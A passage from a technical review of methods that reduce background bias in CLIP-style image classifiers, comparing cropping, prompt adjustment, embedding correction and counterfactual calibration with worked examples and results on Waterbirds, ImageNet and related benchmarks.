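A grey background is unlike most of what CLIP saw in training, and it removes helpful surroundings along with misleading ones. In *Alpha-CLIP*, Sun, Fang and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid both problems by adding a fourth channel to the usual red, green and blue, with a value of 1 for pixels in the region of interest and 0 elsewhere. The weights for this channel start at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like CLIP. They then trained the image encoder on millions of regions paired with descriptions, keeping the text encoder fixed. To preserve CLIP's ability to recognise complete pictures, they also included ordinary captioned pictures with the whole image marked as relevant.

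The AlphaCLIP paper tested its model on ImageNet photographs from 919 classes for which object outlines already existed. With ViT-L/14, standard CLIP scored 73.48%. AlphaCLIP scored 73.37% with the whole picture marked, 75.62% with a box around the object, and 77.41% with the object's exact outline. Standard CLIP scored 73.37% with a red circle drawn around the object, a simpler way to point it out.

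Even a perfect outline raised accuracy by only 3.9 points, a net reduction in errors of about 15%. This is one of the few such measurements on ordinary photographs. It may underestimate the harm that background does, because AlphaCLIP can still use the background. It may also overestimate the harm, because the outline shows which of several objects the label refers to, and that would help even a model that was never misled by scenery.

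Rubinstein and colleagues found that grey backgrounds generally work better than AlphaCLIP's extra channel. When the label guided the choice, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 96.0% with grey backgrounds and 89.1% with the channel. They attribute this to the background still influencing AlphaCLIP. But their grey-background method also enlarges the object, which the extra channel doesn't do, so some of the advantage could come from size.

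When the method chooses the wrong segment, a grey background deletes the object, but AlphaCLIP still receives it because the outline is supplied in an extra channel. This may be why, without the label, grey backgrounds lowered accuracy on ImageNet-9 by 3.3 points, while AlphaCLIP's outlines raised it by 1.0.

### The case for keeping the context

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* that many regular links between objects and backgrounds are real and help to identify objects, but that researchers too often dismiss any such link as a "spurious correlation". They reject the view, shared by all the methods above, that the background is mainly a source of error.

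In their examples, the object alone isn't enough to identify it. Something partly hides the facial markings that would identify a spectacled bear, and the surroundings make the identification easier. In another picture, CLIP labels a tight crop of a car "plug" with a probability of 46%, but labels the whole picture "car" with 80%. Cropping can also correct the label. CLIP labels a clearly visible apple "tennis ball" in the whole picture and "apple" in the crop.

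The argument has a simple basis in probability. Suppose that, for a given class, the object's appearance and its surroundings vary independently. The odds between two names are then a product:

$$\frac{p(a \mid \text{object, context})}{p(b \mid \text{object, context})} = \frac{p(a)}{p(b)} \times \frac{p(\text{object} \mid a)}{p(\text{object} \mid b)} \times \frac{p(\text{context} \mid a)}{p(\text{context} \mid b)}$$

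A distant shape on open water might be a canoe or a log. If the two are equally common, the shape fits a log twice as well, and open water is five times as likely around a canoe, then the odds are 2.5 to 1 in favour of the canoe. A classifier that ignored the water would wrongly choose the log. If the picture were sharp and the shape fitted a canoe a thousand times better than a log, the water would hardly matter. An ideal recogniser would therefore rely on context most when the object is small, blurred or hidden. CLIP is not wrong to do the same, unless it gives the context too much weight or has learned the wrong odds for the pictures at hand.

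There is good evidence that backgrounds carry information useful for classification. In an experiment cited by Janouskova and colleagues, Taesiri's team trained one classifier on the objects in ImageNet photographs and another on the backgrounds. The background classifier correctly labelled nearly 75% of the pictures that the object classifier got wrong.

Fungi are an even clearer case because many species grow only in certain places. Janouskova and colleagues added a written record of the habitat to a classifier that was shown only the fungus, and accuracy, averaged over species, rose from 44.00% to 48.22%. Because the habitat information came from the record, the gain can't be due to a larger crop or a better view. Cropping the photographs lowered the accuracy of BioCLIP, a CLIP model for living things, from 18.58% to 13.64%, although the detector's boxes were also rather crude on these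 pictures.

But a model can still give useful context too much weight. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared COCO photographs in which an object appears with its usual companions and with unusual ones, such as a toaster with a microwave and a toaster with a car. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, scored 11.0 points lower with unusual companions, the largest gap among the five kinds of model compared. Larger models had smaller gaps, but more training data did not help. Gairola and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance on context. However, even an ideal recogniser would show some gap, and the 11 points combine two effects. A familiar companion can raise accuracy above what the object alone would allow, and an unfamiliar one can lower it.

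### Combining the crop with the whole picture

Janouskova and colleagues' own method, called RCOR after the paper's title, classifies both the object and the whole picture and then chooses between the two answers. A detector, OWLv2, proposes boxes without using any class names, and gives each box an objectness score $w_k$ for how likely it is to contain an object of any kind. CLIP, or a similar model, classifies each crop, and $p_k$ is the probability of its top label. The method selects the crop with the highest product $w_k p_k$. With $p_F$ as the top probability for the full picture and $w_1$ as the highest objectness score of any box, it uses the crop's label if

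$$w_k\,p_k > w_1\,p_F$$

and the full picture's label otherwise. If the selected crop is also the most object-like one, the more confident answer wins.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector finds a canoe with an objectness of 0.6 and a dock with 0.4. CLIP labels the first crop "canoe" with a probability of 0.8 and the second "dock" with 0.9. The products are 0.48 and 0.36, so the method selects the canoe. If CLIP labels the whole picture "lakeshore" with 0.7, its product is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is below 0.48, so the answer is "canoe". If the canoe were blurred and CLIP gave its crop only 0.5, the product would be 0.30. The method would then select the dock, compare 0.36 with 0.42, and answer "lakeshore". The rule needs no training and is easy to inspect, but it relies on CLIP's confidence, which the softmax can make high even when the scores differ only slightly.

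The main tests used SigLIP 2, a newer CLIP-style model. The first three datasets in the table mostly show objects in their usual settings. Hard ImageNet has 15 classes that are strongly tied to their backgrounds. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because classifiers got them wrong, and ObjectNet shows everyday objects with deliberately varied backgrounds and viewpoints.

| Test | Whole picture | Object crop | RCOR |
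|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.12% | 77.15% | 82.41% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 76.15% | 71.87% | 76.83% |
| Hard ImageNet | 74.40% | 57.33% | 73.07% |
| CounterAnimal, easy | 91.95% | 90.96% | 92.58% |
| CounterAnimal, hard | 82.42% | 83.02% | 84.31% |
| ImageNet-A | 60.93% | 64.63% | 65.87% |
| ObjectNet | 60.68% | 59.44% | 64.00% |

Using only the crop lowers accuracy by 5 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and by 17 on Hard ImageNet, compared with using the whole picture. Combining the crop with the whole picture beats either alone on six of the seven tests, but on Hard ImageNet it still does worse than the whole picture. The gain over the whole picture is only 0.3 points on ordinary photographs, compared with 4.9 on ImageNet-A.

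Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain comes from having two predictions instead of one. Zooming in also explains part of it. For ConvNeXt, a network trained on ImageNet labels, cropping to the centre of the picture raised accuracy on ObjectNet from 25.70% to 37.53%, nearly matching RCOR's 37.86%. On ImageNet-A, the centre crop reached only 13.77%, against RCOR's 25.64%, so finding the object matters when it could be anywhere in the picture.

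They also compared RCOR with guided cropping, using CLIP's ViT-B/32. RCOR added 2.50 points on ImageNet and 9.59 on ImageNet-A, while guided cropping added 1.05 and 2.60. The two sets of experiments had different baselines, probably because of different prompts, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

### Missing context or the wrong box?

The losses from cropping are weaker evidence for the value of context than they seem, because a crop can also fail by showing the wrong object. If an ImageNet photograph labeled "bucket" also shows a person, a crop of the person will produce an error whether or not context matters.

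To separate these causes, Janouskova and colleagues used the correct label to find the box. They report this only for classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, so the results may not carry over to CLIP. EVA-02 in the table is much larger than ConvNeXt.

| Test and model | Whole picture | Crop found without the label | Crop found with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt | 82.35% | 82.23% | 83.68% |
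| ImageNet, EVA-02 | 90.05% | 88.56% | 89.51% |
| Hard ImageNet, ConvNeXt | 81.33% | 76.40% | 66.27% |
| Hard ImageNet, EVA-02 | 90.00% | 86.13% | 79.47% |

On ordinary photographs, a better box recovers much or all of the accuracy lost by cropping. ConvNeXt does better with the right crop than with the whole picture. The 5 points that SigLIP 2 loses on ImageNet could therefore be due largely to wrong boxes. A broader crop covering all the detected objects recovered 2 of those points, either because it is more likely to contain the right object or because it keeps more of the scene.

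On Hard ImageNet, by contrast, cropping gave poor results. Janouskova and colleagues blame the detector, but the crops found with the label did even worse than the others, so these classifiers must have been using the surroundings. After further training on cropped objects, ConvNeXt reached 80.93% with the label-guided crops, almost as much as with whole pictures. The objects therefore contained nearly enough information, but the original model had not learned to use it.

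### Newer methods and their cost

Guided cropping was limited because it needed the class to find the object and the object to identify the class. *LAGO* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by first searching for object-like regions without using class names and making a provisional guess at the class from them. It then uses that guess to look for further regions, relying on it more when CLIP is more confident. The final score combines close crops of the object, wider crops that include context, and the whole picture.

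Leaving out either the close crops or the wider ones lowered accuracy by about 0.5 points, a small effect that supports the idea that object and context complement each other. LAGO's highest published scores warrant some caution because the researchers used each test's correct labels to choose the best of 330 settings for it. With settings fixed in advance, LAGO was more accurate than classifying the whole image, by 7.01 points on ImageNet-A and 0.20 on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings. It also beat a method that uses 120 random crops, by 2.80 points on ImageNet-A and 0.76 on CUB's bird species.

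In *CLIP-Guided Label-Free Discriminative Region Scoring for Fine-Grained Classification* (2026), random crops consistently worked better than regions from the segmentation model SAM for distinguishing similar classes, even though random cropping makes no attempt to find the object. The test trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features instead of using zero-shot prompts, but it suggests that a precise outline is not always worth the effort. A random crop keeps some of the surroundings and looks like an ordinary photograph.

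All of these methods need far more computation than standard CLIP, which encodes each picture once. Guided cropping runs its detector five times, once for each of five class names, and in its best version has CLIP encode 11 crops. Searching for all five names in a single run takes less computation, but with plain class names as prompts it lowered ViT-B/32's accuracy on small objects by 0.4 to 1.3 points. OCCAM's entropy rule passes every segment through five CLIP models, so a picture with eight segments needs 40 encodings. LAGO examines 120 regions as well as the whole picture, and its search makes it slower than the random-crop method with the same number of regions.

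The tool that finds the object can also require a lot of computation. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) decided against removing backgrounds at test time because it adds computation to every prediction and requires a reliable way to extract the object. In their experiments, the general-purpose segmentation model SAM 3 was about 30 times as large as a specialised one.

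Backgrounds can also mislead SAM 3 when it has to name the object itself. As a zero-shot classifier on Waterbirds, it had a worst-group accuracy of 38.0%, not much better than the 31.5% that Roder and Schweighofer measured for CLIP. The multimodal assistant Qwen3-VL, which they told to ignore the background, reached 70.6%. Because SAM 3 has this weakness, it is safer to give the detector a general description that fits every candidate class. For their habitat experiment, Janouskova and colleagues searched for "a mushroom" and left the species to the classifier. A user sorting birds could do the same with "bird", but ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for one such word.

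## Correcting prompts and embeddings at test time

Cropping helps only if the detector finds the right object. Other methods keep the whole image and leave the model's weights unchanged, but alter the prompts or embeddings before CLIP compares the image with the text. Most need no detector, but nearly all need some advance information about the backgrounds that might mislead CLIP.

### Naming the background in the prompt

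PerceptionCLIP, the method of An and colleagues, has CLIP infer the background first and then mentions it in the prompt for every class. For a bird over a lake, the prompts become "a photo of a landbird, on water" and "a photo of a waterbird, on water". CLIP may misjudge the background, so the method doesn't settle on one. It gives each background $z$ on a list a probability, classifies the picture once for each, and averages the results:

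$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\,p(z \mid x)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that CLIP assigns a probability of 0.9 to a water background and 0.1 to a land background. If "landbird" gets a probability of 0.6 with the water prompts and 0.2 with the land prompts, its total is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, and CLIP predicts "landbird".

CLIP is only moderately good at the first step. When An and colleagues altered half the ImageNet photographs, for example by turning them upside down or adding fog, CLIP correctly classified photographs as altered or unaltered about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They found that flattening the context probabilities before averaging usually helps.

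It is less obvious why the second step should work, since adding "on water" to both prompts raises both scores. If a prompt's embedding were simply the sum of a class part and a background part, the water in a picture would favour "waterbird" by exactly as much as before. Naming the background can therefore help only through how the text encoder combines the words. "Waterbird" already implies water, so "on water" adds little to it, but the phrase may bring "landbird" much closer to pictures of lakes, which would reduce the advantage the water gives "waterbird".

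The same mechanism can add bias. Peng and colleagues theorize that training strengthens the text encoder's interaction term for pairs that often occur together, so "a waterbird on water" might match a lake especially well. They also tried different scene descriptions on two pictures, one of an albatross and one of a tabby cat, both in unusual settings. Detailed, accurate descriptions corrected both labels, vague ones such as "with trees" helped somewhat, and wrong ones could make the predictions worse.

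On Waterbirds, An and colleagues' own worst-group accuracies are just as mixed:

| Prompts | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird only | 16.1% | 47.3% | 26.8% | 44.6% |
| With "on land" or "on water" | 16.1% | 66.1% | 16.1% | 44.9% |
| With more specific backgrounds | 35.7% | 60.3% | 41.1% | 61.1% |

Naming land or water in the prompt helps one model a lot, harms another and does almost nothing for the other two. Naming more specific backgrounds, such as "in forest", helps all four, although ViT-B/32's average accuracy falls from 87.3% to 78.6%.

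On ordinary ImageNet photographs, naming the background in the prompt raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 66.72% to 67.98%, slightly below the 68.32% reached with the 80 standard templates. An experiment with altered photographs suggests that some gains of this kind have little to do with context. Naming the correct alteration raised accuracy by an average of 1.16 points, but naming a wrong one raised it by 0.57 and adding a random string by 0.64.

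### Choosing the template with the widest spread

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, avoid the need for a list of backgrounds. For each picture, their method tries CLIP's 80 standard templates and measures how far apart each one puts the classes. With $s_{ij}$ as the cosine between the picture and class $i$ in template $j$, the spread is

$$\sigma_j = \max_i s_{ij} - \min_i s_{ij}$$

The method classifies the picture with the template whose class scores have the widest spread. Ye and colleagues reason that background bias brings the scores of the right and wrong classes close together, while a template that captures the object separates them.

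But a wide spread can equally mean that CLIP is confidently wrong. With two classes, the spread is the gap between their scores, whichever is higher. Suppose one template gives a landbird on water 0.27 for "landbird" and 0.26 for "waterbird", and another gives 0.25 and 0.29. The method would use the second template and misclassify the bird. Ye and colleagues' theorem has the same problem, because its proof assumes that a strong bias pushes the right class's probability close to zero, which would make the gap wide. With a thousand classes, the lowest score will usually belong to an irrelevant class, so the spread is also a poor measure of the gap between the top two.

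Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Feature Eraser*, give an example of misplaced confidence. CLIP labelled a picture of a deer in a desert "camel". It labelled the background alone "camel" with a probability of 99% and the deer alone "deer" with 97%. The researchers also tested an older method that tunes the prompt to make CLIP's predictions more confident. The method lowered ViT-B/32's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 40.0% to 34.4%, and on a test with camels and deer from 66.4% to 55.3%, though it helped on a third test.

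Choosing by spread still works better than this objection suggests. Across five CLIP-type models, Ye and colleagues report an average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 44.9%, compared with 36.7% for the unmodified models. Picking a template at random gave 40.1%, so a little more than half of the gain comes from choosing by spread and the rest from dropping the default prompt.

The supporting evidence is that templates with wider spreads had higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair. This correlation is between whole templates, some of which may simply suit the dataset better, so it doesn't show that the widest spread for a particular picture indicates the right class. One could test this by using the template with the widest average spread for every picture.

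### Moving the image embedding away from the background

RoboShot, a method by Adila and colleagues, changes the image embedding instead. It prompts a language model for features that might mislead or help CLIP on a task, and embeds the answers with CLIP's text encoder. It then removes the part of the image embedding along the misleading directions and strengthens the part along the helpful ones. The removal is the same kind of projection that *SwordBench* tests, but the directions come from text rather than sample pictures.

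Lu, Chai and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, object that projection distorts the image embeddings and makes them less diverse. They prefer to shift them. For a picture with background $a$, their method, TIE, computes

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \lambda_a \mathbf{v}_a$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the image embedding, $\mathbf{v}_a$ is the text embedding of a phrase such as "a photo with a water background", and $\lambda_a$ is the average of $\mathbf{v}_a\cdot\mathbf{h}$ over all pictures with that background. TIE needs to know each picture's background. A variant called TIE* has CLIP guess it.

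TIE shifts every picture on water by the same vector, so it changes the gap between two names' scores by the same amount in all of them. Suppose the text for the water background has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with "waterbird" and 0.70 with "landbird", and $\lambda_a$ is 0.25. "Waterbird" then loses 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025 relative to "landbird" in every water picture. That would reverse a 0.02 lead for "waterbird" whether the lead was mistaken or correct. Projection instead adjusts each picture according to how closely it matches the description of water.

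Lu and colleagues compare the two in a simplified model, where a picture has a background feature and an object feature, each averaging +1 or −1. The text for the background should point only along the background feature, but it may also include some of the object feature. If both features have a variance of 1 and the class prompts weight the object twice as heavily as the background, the worst-group accuracy is 67% without any correction. Their definitions then give:

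| Object feature in the background text, relative to the background feature | Projection | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 81% |
| Half as strong | 67% | 73% |
| Equally strong | 50% | 75% |

Projection works slightly better when the text describes the background perfectly, but it gets worse quickly when the description is inaccurate. This matters in practice because CLIP's embedding of "water" probably includes some information about the birds that live there.

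In tests on real models, neither method is reliable. Ye and colleagues ran both on Waterbirds, with these worst-group accuracies:

| Model | Unmodified | Random template | Widest spread (SAGE) | RoboShot | TIE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 41.0% | 45.8% | 41.3% | 27.6% | 34.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.5% | 34.2% | 46.0% | 39.3% | 55.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.6% | 39.6% | 47.8% | 48.1% | 39.1% |
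| ALIGN | 50.0% | 46.6% | 47.0% | 38.3% | 42.2% |
| AltCLIP | 37.2% | 34.1% | 42.6% | 54.2% | 21.0% |

RoboShot helps three models and harms two, and it lowers the five models' average accuracy from 84.1% to 71.4%. TIE* helps two and harms three. These figures come from a competing paper, and Lu and colleagues report significant improvements with their own method. But Ma and colleagues also tested RoboShot on ViT-B/32 and found a gain of 12.2 points on Waterbirds, close to the competing paper's 11.8. In their test with camels and deer, RoboShot lost 5.6 points.

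### Reference pictures for each class and background

*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* corrects CLIP's scores using sample pictures of every combination of class and background. It builds on the idea that CLIP's embeddings form uneven clouds, with common kinds of picture near the centre and rare ones further out. With ViT-L/14, landbirds on water were closer to the prompt "a photo of a waterbird" than waterbirds on land were, using a distance measure that accounts for each cloud's shape.

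The method collects a small reference set for each group, such as landbirds on water, choosing pictures whose average embedding is close to the group's average. For a new picture, it finds the $k$ nearest reference pictures in each group and computes a sparsity $D$. This compares the new picture's distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour with the same distance for those neighbours. A value near 1 means that the picture fits into the group, and a larger value means that it lies outside. The method then divides the score for each group's prompt:

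$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s}{(D+\varepsilon)^{\lambda}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The method assigns the picture the class with the highest corrected score, with each class's average over backgrounds included as an additional candidate.

Suppose a landbird on water scores 0.27 with "a waterbird with water" and 0.26 with "a landbird with water". If the sparsities are 1.3 and 1.1 and $\lambda$ is 1, the scores become 0.208 and 0.236, and the prediction changes to "landbird". CLIP's cosines are usually so close together that a modest difference in sparsity outweighs the gap between them. Unless $\lambda$ is small, the reference pictures may therefore affect the answer more than the prompts do.

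The paper reports consistent improvements in worst-group and average accuracy. It calls the method zero-shot because the model's weights stay fixed. But the reference pictures need class labels, even in the version where CLIP predicts the backgrounds, so the method isn't zero-shot in the sense of needing no labelled examples.

Its theoretical argument is that the sparsity term restores information about the density of each group, which cosine similarity ignores. This assumes that the logarithm of $D$ tracks the density, up to a limited error. However, $D$ compares a picture with its own neighbours, so it can be close to 1 in both dense and sparse groups. The error might therefore be as large as the differences the correction is meant to capture.

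### A spider on the beach

Ma and colleagues' main example is a spider on a beach, which CLIP labels a crab, as it did with one of Agarwal and colleagues' edited pictures. On generated pictures of spiders on beaches, ViT-B/32 chose correctly between "spider" and "crab" only 42% of the time. When they isolated the spider from the background with a segmentation model, accuracy rose to 90%. CLIP could evidently tell spiders from crabs, but the beach often led it to the wrong label.

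Their method uses the background to correct the prompt. The words "a photo of a" enter the text encoder as a series of vectors, and the method adjusts these vectors separately for each test picture. It shows CLIP the background on its own and changes the prompt until CLIP finds all classes about equally likely. Formally, it minimises

$$L = \text{KL}\big(p(y \mid \text{background}) \,\|\, \text{uniform}\big)$$

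where KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A prompt that made every picture look equally like a spider and a crab would also achieve this, so the method also rewards confident predictions on the part of the picture it wants to keep. Finally, CLIP classifies the whole picture with the adjusted prompt.

The worst-group accuracies for ViT-B/32 were:

| Test | Unmodified | Background masked | Prompt adjusted |
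|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 40.0% | 51.5% | 65.3% |
| Camels and deer | 66.4% | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Spiders and crabs | 42.0% | 90.4% | 94.7% |

Masking the background is the fairer comparison, because both methods depend on the same segmentation. On the two generated tests, masking alone accounts for most of the improvement. Adjusting the prompt adds more on Waterbirds, but it requires a small optimisation for every picture.

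Ma and colleagues also tried the method without segmentation on hard classes from collections of real photographs, using the four corner patches of each picture as a stand-in for the background. On bird species from CUB, this raised accuracy from 12.1% to 26.2%. Patches from random places, which often include part of the bird, raised it to 30.9%. On classes from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, corner and random patches both raised accuracy from 23.2% to 42.4%.

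Ma and colleagues take this as a sign of flexibility, since the method still makes CLIP less likely to classify a picture by one part alone. Another explanation is that CLIP scores some class names higher whatever the picture shows. Making the names equally likely on any uninformative patch would correct this bias, and would help most on classes chosen because CLIP did badly on them. In that case, much of the gain on real photographs may have little to do with backgrounds.

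### Counterfactual calibration

Peng and colleagues try to estimate which label CLIP would choose if the object were somewhere else. Their method works on the patch contributions that add up to the image embedding, the same ones that Gandelsman and colleagues use for their heatmaps. It has four steps:

1. Score every patch against every class name and convert the scores to values between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$. The value for a class is the patch's object weight for that class. Its background weight is 1 minus its highest value for any class.
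2. Average the patch contributions with these weights, leaving out patches whose weight is below about 0.3. This gives a background embedding and, for each of CLIP's five highest-scoring names, an object embedding.
3. Subtract a fraction $f$ of the background's score from the score of the whole picture.
4. Mix the object embedding with the embeddings of other scenes, score each mixture, subtract the same fraction of that scene's own score, and average the results.

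The final score combines steps 3 and 4, usually with 60% to 80% of the weight on step 4. Names outside the top five get only the correction in step 3.

For a class $c$, step 3 computes

$$S_c(\text{image}) - f\,S_c(\text{background})$$

In an invented example, a photo of a landbird on water scores 25 for "landbird" and 27 for "waterbird", while the background alone scores 20 and 26. Subtracting half the background scores ($f$ = 0.5) gives 25 − 10 = 15 for "landbird" and 27 − 13 = 14 for "waterbird", so the correct label now scores higher. Any $f$ above 1/3 would correct the label in this example.

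Too large a fraction causes the opposite error. Suppose a waterbird in front of the same lake scores 24 for "landbird" and 28 for "waterbird". With $f$ = 0.5, the corrected scores are 14 and 15, so the label is still correct. With $f$ = 1, which Peng and colleagues normally use, they are 4 and 2, and the waterbird is labelled a landbird. Step 4 can change the outcome.

Step 4 is meant to imitate an experiment in which the same bird appears in many places. For one scene, the mixed embedding is $\alpha$ times the object plus $1-\alpha$ times the scene, with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.7. If $f$ is 1 and one ignores the rescaling of the mixture to length 1, the score for that scene simplifies to

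$$\alpha\,\big(S_c(\text{object}) - S_c(\text{scene})\big)$$

Averaging over hundreds of scenes is then nearly the same as subtracting the class's average score on those scenes. Step 4 therefore mostly compares the object's score for each name with how strongly that name matches scenery in general. The correction is sensible, but it can't reproduce how the encoder would represent the bird in a forest.

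Step 1 also relies on the associations that the method is supposed to remove when it sorts patches. A patch of water that matches "waterbird" gets a high object weight for that class and therefore a low background weight. The problem should be worse when the list includes place names. In the canoe photograph, the water would match "lakeshore", so the method might treat the lake as an object and subtract very little.

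### Results on composites and photographs

Peng and colleagues tested three sources of scenes: photographs from Places, the backgrounds of other pictures in the same batch, and scene descriptions written by a language model. Accuracies for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds were:

| Scenes | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 95.3% | 52.5% | 71.0% | 92.5% |
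| Photographs from Places | 92.8% | 93.1% | 86.8% | 82.1% |
| Other pictures in the batch | 93.8% | 89.0% | 85.7% | 90.8% |
| Written descriptions | 95.6% | 94.0% | 83.0% | 80.8% |

The best version raises worst-group accuracy from 52.5% to 85.7%. In the same tests, head removal reaches 75.3% and PerceptionCLIP with specific backgrounds reaches 75.1%. Waterbirds on water lose 10 to 12 points in the other two versions, as one would expect if the correction subtracts too much. The best version varies by model. For ViT-H/14, it uses written descriptions and reaches 68.4%, slightly above PerceptionCLIP's 66.8%.

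The benefit is much smaller on UrbanCars. With the scene changed, ViT-B/16's accuracy rises from 37.2% to 48.0% in the best version, still below the 50% expected from guessing. For ViT-L/14, it rises only from 32.8% to 36.0%, while accuracy on the usual combinations of car, scene and companion object rises from 80.4% to 88.4%. If the method mainly reduced the influence of the scene, the gains should be larger when the scene misleads. For each of the four models, either head removal or PerceptionCLIP does better on the pictures with changed scenes, but usually lowers accuracy elsewhere.

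NICO's real photographs leave less room for improvement. Peng and colleagues report each class's accuracy in its worst setting, averaged over the classes. The version with written descriptions raises this average from 88.5% to 89.4% for ViT-B/32 and from 89.9% to 92.8% for ViT-B/16.

To test whether the scenes need to be meaningful, Peng and colleagues replaced them with random vectors. Average accuracy on Waterbirds was:

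| Model | Unmodified | Random vectors | Written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 64.9% | 65.2% | 83.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.2% | 59.9% | 89.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.7% | 77.4% | 91.9% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.6% | 69.6% | 88.7% |

Random vectors barely help two models and badly harm the other two, so the scenes matter. This fits the simplified formula for step 4. A random vector matches one name slightly better than the other by chance, so subtracting its score shifts the balance between them in an arbitrary direction.

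### Advance knowledge, tuning and prompts

Waterbirds is an easy place to apply these methods because everyone knows that the misleading cue is land or water. They differ in what a user would have to supply for a new task, besides the class names:

| Method | What the user supplies |
|---|---|
| PerceptionCLIP | A list of possible backgrounds |
| Widest spread (SAGE) | A set of prompt templates |
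| RoboShot | A language model that can name the misleading features |
| TIE* | Descriptions of all possible backgrounds, and pictures to average over |
| Density-aware translation | Possible backgrounds, and labelled pictures of each class |
| Adjusting the prompt on the background | An outline of the background, patches, or unrelated pictures |
| Counterfactual calibration | A varied set of scenes |

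In *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026) also see such requirements as an obstacle to wider use and propose a method that needs no labels.

For counterfactual calibration, Peng and colleagues picked 16 kinds of scene by hand for each test set after looking at its backgrounds, so the choice of scenes was not fully neutral. Their external scenes for Waterbirds come from Places, which also supplied the backgrounds of the test pictures. They also asked the language model to write descriptions covering the full range of environments in the dataset.

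They also used a different number of scenes for each model on Waterbirds, from 270 for the two smallest to 90 for the largest. They show how accuracy on Waterbirds changes with the number of scenes and the two main weights, but don't mention a separate validation set. They also state that they "select the best round as the result". The 33-point gain for ViT-L/14 is too large to come from these choices alone, but someone who had to fix the settings in advance should expect a smaller gain.

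Within each paper, the methods mostly start from the same baseline. The disagreement between published Waterbirds baselines affects comparisons across these papers too, as their worst-group accuracies for unmodified CLIP show:

| Source | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 27.5% | 27.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | 40.0% | 32.9% |
| An and colleagues | 47.3% | 44.6% |
| Peng and colleagues | 34.6% | 52.5% |

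The size of the improvement can vary just as much. ViT-L/14 gained 0.3 points when An and colleagues named only land or water, and 18.2 points when Peng and colleagues ran the same method with their own prompts and weights.

In all four papers, CLIP has to choose between "landbird" and "waterbird". Rubinstein and colleagues got 83.6% by using species names in the prompts, without any correction. That is only two points below the best result of counterfactual calibration, although the two models were trained on different data. Nobody seems to have tested whether the correction methods still help when the prompts name the species.

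## Retraining the encoder, and labelling regions in detection and segmentation

Correcting prompts and embeddings at test time leaves CLIP's weights unchanged, so an encoder that links lakes with waterbirds will still do so. Retraining can weaken that link. Many retraining methods come from research on object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object and names it, and on segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. Both tasks involve labelling parts of a picture, but CLIP learned to match whole pictures with captions.

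A box around the canoe may not remove the lake's influence on the label, because the box can contain more than the canoe and the encoder can mix information about the lake into the canoe's own patch tokens.

### A cat on a car

*The Devil Is in the Object Boundary* (Shi and Yang, 2024) gives an example of a cat sitting on a car. The box around the car also contains the cat, and CLIP scores "cat" higher than "car" for that crop. A detector trained on labelled boxes could learn to name the object that fits the box most tightly. CLIP's training doesn't teach it to favour that object, since a caption for the crop could mention either one.

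They also cropped 100 objects from each of COCO's 80 categories and had CLIP choose among the 80 names. Accuracy averaged 43.2%, but was above 90% for cats and dogs and below 20% for people. Neighbouring objects probably cause only some of these errors, because many COCO objects are small or partly hidden. The names may also matter, since captions often say "man" or "surfer" instead of "person", and a crop of a surfer also matches "surfboard". *CLIPSelf* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 63.8% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 in a similar test, so the figure also depends a lot on the model or the prompts.

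To avoid the cat-and-car problem, Shi and Yang reverse the usual order by comparing every patch with the class names before grouping the matching patches into objects. This separates the cat from the car only if each patch token mainly represents its own part of the image. They use a convolutional CLIP, where this is truer than in a vision transformer.

### Patch tokens that describe the whole picture

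Some open-vocabulary detectors and segmenters crop each candidate region and have CLIP classify the crop. Others train a separate network to reproduce CLIP's embeddings of such crops. A third group runs CLIP once on the whole picture and averages the patch tokens inside each box or mask. This takes much less computation, but self-attention has already mixed information from the rest of the picture into every token.

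Wu and colleagues measured the mixing by comparing each patch token of a ViT-B/16 with 50 whole pictures, including the one it came from. Its own picture was the closest match 67.0% of the time. When they compared the tokens with 50 cropped regions instead, the token's own region was the closest only 34.7% of the time. Regions may be harder to tell apart than pictures, which would exaggerate the difference, and for ViT-L/14 the two figures were almost equal (46.1% and 45.2%). Still, a token from the canoe clearly carries a lot of information about the scene.

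The object can also affect how CLIP labels the background. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* shows a picture of a bird in which CLIP's best label is "bird" at every location, including the background.

### Making the last layer local

A common remedy changes the last attention layer without any training. Normally, the layer updates patch $i$ by adding a weighted average over all patches:

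$$y_i = x_i + P\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

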